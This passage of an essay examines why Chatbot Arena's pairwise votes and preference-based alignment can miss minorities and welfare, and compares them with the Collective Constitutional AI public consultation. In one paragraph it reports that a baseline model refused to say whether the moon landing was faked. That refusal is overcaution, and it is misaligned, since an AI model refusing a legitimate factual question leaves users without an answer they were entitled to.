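The right-hand side grows as A's strength r_A grows, so an option with a higher average win rate must have a higher strength. The result assumes unlimited votes, the same mix of opponents for every option, and a separate, freely adjustable score for each option, as models have on Arena. A reward model has to score endless different answers with one shared set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can score an answer above one that everyone ranked higher.

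A Borda count can overrule a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. Most people prefer blue, but the Borda count ranks red first because red wins seven individual comparisons and blue wins six.

One argument for Red is that nobody ranks it last. A company that has to give everyone the same chatbot might reasonably want the broadly acceptable option. Halpern and colleagues state the usual criticism, which is that a rule that picks such options favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

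Borda counts also reward dishonest voting. If the three blue supporters pretended to like red least, red would drop to four wins and blue would come first. Arena's blind battles give some protection, because voters have to recognise the models to vote tactically.

### The minority that pairwise votes can't reveal

The votes may not even show that a large minority exists. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical populations, one divided and one varied, each choosing among six models named a to f. In the divided population, 60% of people rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse order. In the varied population, ten different rankings are equally common, chosen so that the results of every pairing match those in the divided population. In both, the model earlier in the alphabet wins every pairing 60 to 40, so Bradley-Terry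 produces the same ranking.

Suppose each person tries the top three models to find one they like. Everyone's favourite is among a, b and c in the varied population, but 40% of people in the divided population get the three models they like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test for this. A list of the top k models passes if no more than one person in k prefers any one missing model to everything on the list. For a top three the limit is 33%, so the divided population's list fails, because 40% prefer f to all three models on it.

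They applied the test to simulated users based on Arena's July 2025 release. Each of the 20 largest prompt categories supplied a typical ranking of 20 leading models, and the simulated users' rankings varied around these. When the rankings varied little, the Bradley-Terry list failed at the top four and the top five. With more variation it failed only at the top five, and with the most variation it passed at every length. The failures are few and the users weren't real voters, but a failed top five means that more than a fifth of the simulated users preferred one missing model to all five on the list.

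The ranking methods that Haghtalab and colleagues designed passed at every length, but they need several votes from each person, on pairs chosen using that person's earlier votes. Arena's voters cast an average of 2.7 votes each in its first nine months.

Researchers looking for this kind of disagreement in real votes have had trouble separating it from chance. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times. With Bradley-Terry scores, the correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one averaged only 0.04. But each person had entered an average of 59 different prompts, which would give each of 20 models about six appearances. Rankings based on so few appearances would look erratic even if everyone had the same tastes. With Elo scores on the same votes, the average correlation was 0.43, which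 also suggests that the scoring method and the small samples explain much of the difference between individual and overall rankings.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72% of decisive votes in the July 2025 release cancel out, meaning that another vote on the same two models went the other way. Ordinary uncertainty would produce this much cancellation even without deep conflict between groups. If the stronger model won 64 of every 100 battles, its 36 losses would cancel 36 of its wins, so 72% of votes would cancel.

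The comparison of languages is more suggestive. Grok 4 ranked among the top five models overall but last of 52 in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. But some rankings used as few as 50 votes, or about two appearances per model, so some of the differences between languages are probably noise.

### How much a vote can miss about people's welfare

Even a representative electorate can choose badly if some people care much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants (US government aid for low-income students), but a poorer student may depend on that information. If, for example, 80% of users lose one unit of value when the answer includes it and the other 20% gain 20 units, the average user gains 3.2 units.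 But if everyone votes for the answer they prefer, the answer with the grant information loses 80 to 20 and trails by about 240 Arena points.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons, however many there are. They also found that the ranking by votes matches the ranking by average value if people's differences amount to the same kind of random variation for every option. The mismatch comes from systematic differences, like those between rich and poor students. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution that giving the strongest feelings full weight could let a few people with extreme preferences decide for everyone.

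Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the loss could get. They assume that each person values every option between 0 and 1 and votes according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A number β measures how reliably a person's votes follow those values. The researchers define distortion as

best achievable average value / average value of the option chosen

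so a distortion of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had. If each person votes once, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. The worst case for a Borda count is higher than this, but it can't exceed the square of it.

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst case, best possible rule | Upper limit on Borda's worst case |
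|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | 25 |

More reliable voters make the worst case worse, because when people almost always pick the option they prefer, their votes don't show how strongly they prefer it. With β at 5, suppose that 20% of people value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0, while 80% value the special option at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority chooses the special option 99.3% of the time, and the majority, who hardly care, choose it 38% of the time. Overall, the special option wins half of its comparisons, as every other option does, even though its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

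Gölz and colleagues apply these results to Arena because it fits the same statistical model to its votes. In the worst case, the top-ranked AI model could be far less useful to the average person than another on the leaderboard. They add that this gap could be unlimited if Arena pairs models unevenly, and they worry that it shows new and highly ranked models more often. Arena reweights votes, which should reduce that risk.

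These theorems set limits on what could happen, but we can't tell from Arena's votes how large the loss actually is. It may be small if most people want roughly the same things from a chatbot. The theorems do show that a ranking by preference isn't necessarily a ranking by usefulness, even with millions of honest votes.

Collecting slightly more information from each voter would help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can, under some conditions, reveal the different types of voter in a population, while one comparison per person can't. The time people take to decide may also indicate how much they care.

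Another approach is to give different users different answers. If half of users want only answer A and half want only answer B, any fixed choice or mixture satisfies people half of the time on average, but a chatbot that can tell the groups apart can satisfy everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a training method that matches the best possible guarantee for every named group at once, even when the groups overlap.

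The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a leading method that ignores groups. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than answering whatever chatbot users ask. The method also requires knowing which groups each user belongs to, and Arena's voters are anonymous.

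### Asking the public for rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried consulting the public directly. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region, and told them in the instructions that the process would produce rules for training an AI chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Software then sorted them into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement as

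share of one group that agrees × share of the other group that agrees

Only statements that scored about 0.72 or higher were kept. A statement could reach that score only if at least 72% of each group agreed with it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because a statement with majority support can still fail. Suppose two-thirds of people are in one group, where 95% support a statement, and the rest are in another, where only 40% support it. The statement has 77% support overall, but it fails because its score is only 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40). A minority too small or scattered to form its own group could not block a statement this way.

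The same rule would give a different answer to the invented question about style. The long style would score 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26 and the short one 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21, so neither would become a rule. A developer would get no guidance on length but would see that the public is divided, whereas a leaderboard would rank one style first.

The researchers rewrote the chosen statements as principles and trained a model with Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model judges answers by written rules. They trained a second model on Anthropic's existing principles and kept everything else the same. The two sets of principles shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and the needs of disabled people.

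The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than the other model in all nine areas of a standard test, and it scored about the same in mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political survey questions, the first model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans of every political leaning. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. These differences broadly fit the rules, though the researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed them.

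The organisers still had a lot of control. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion. Participants submitted 1,127, but the organisers kept only 275 after removing duplicates and unsuitable ones. They set the cutoff so that the public's rules would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without that filter produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the screening may have excluded many people whom chatbots would later affect. Participants also could not make Anthropic use the result.

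Even so, the process met more of the conditions for public input than Arena does. It had a defined population, a stated purpose and a rule designed to protect a dissenting group. Ovadya and colleagues count it among the early steps toward democratic AI. It couldn't replace Arena, because knowing that a thousand people want a chatbot to be clear doesn't show which of two models explains a tax form more clearly.

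### Is Arena only a consumer test?

Arena could reply that it compares products and has never claimed to hold a vote on values. A magazine that tests washing machines doesn't need a representative sample of citizens. LMArena's statements that the leaderboard shows which models "people genuinely prefer" and that everyone votes differently "and that's okay" are consistent with that reply.

The reply is right that Arena doesn't claim to speak for voters on moral questions, but Arena does claim more influence than a consumer test usually has. In the same explanation, it tells visitors that their preferences have "already changed how models are trained, which ones get released", and what laboratories improve next. LMArena's stated vision is to let people try the best AI systems and "shape their future through collective feedback". Washing-machine makers also design for tests, but they don't normally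 get the testers' individual judgments before a product goes on sale and use them to build it.

Arena also tends to generalise from its voters to people in general. It says pre-release testing helps optimise models for "millions of real people's preferences", which is accurate for the site's visitors but unsupported as a claim about everyone who will use the models. Jung and colleagues similarly object that others use these preference judgments in ways that blur what they were meant to measure. The French site Compar:IA is more explicit about such limits. Termignon and colleagues report that its visitors must also tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data.

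How much legitimacy a developer needs depends on what it uses the votes to decide. If it wants to know which model writes working code, self-selected programmers may be better judges than a cross-section of the public. It needs more legitimacy if it uses the votes to decide when a model should refuse. Arena's voters very rarely choose refusals, and the person voting is the one who wanted the answer. People the answer could harm, such as the target of a fraud or a threatening message, have no vote in that comparison.
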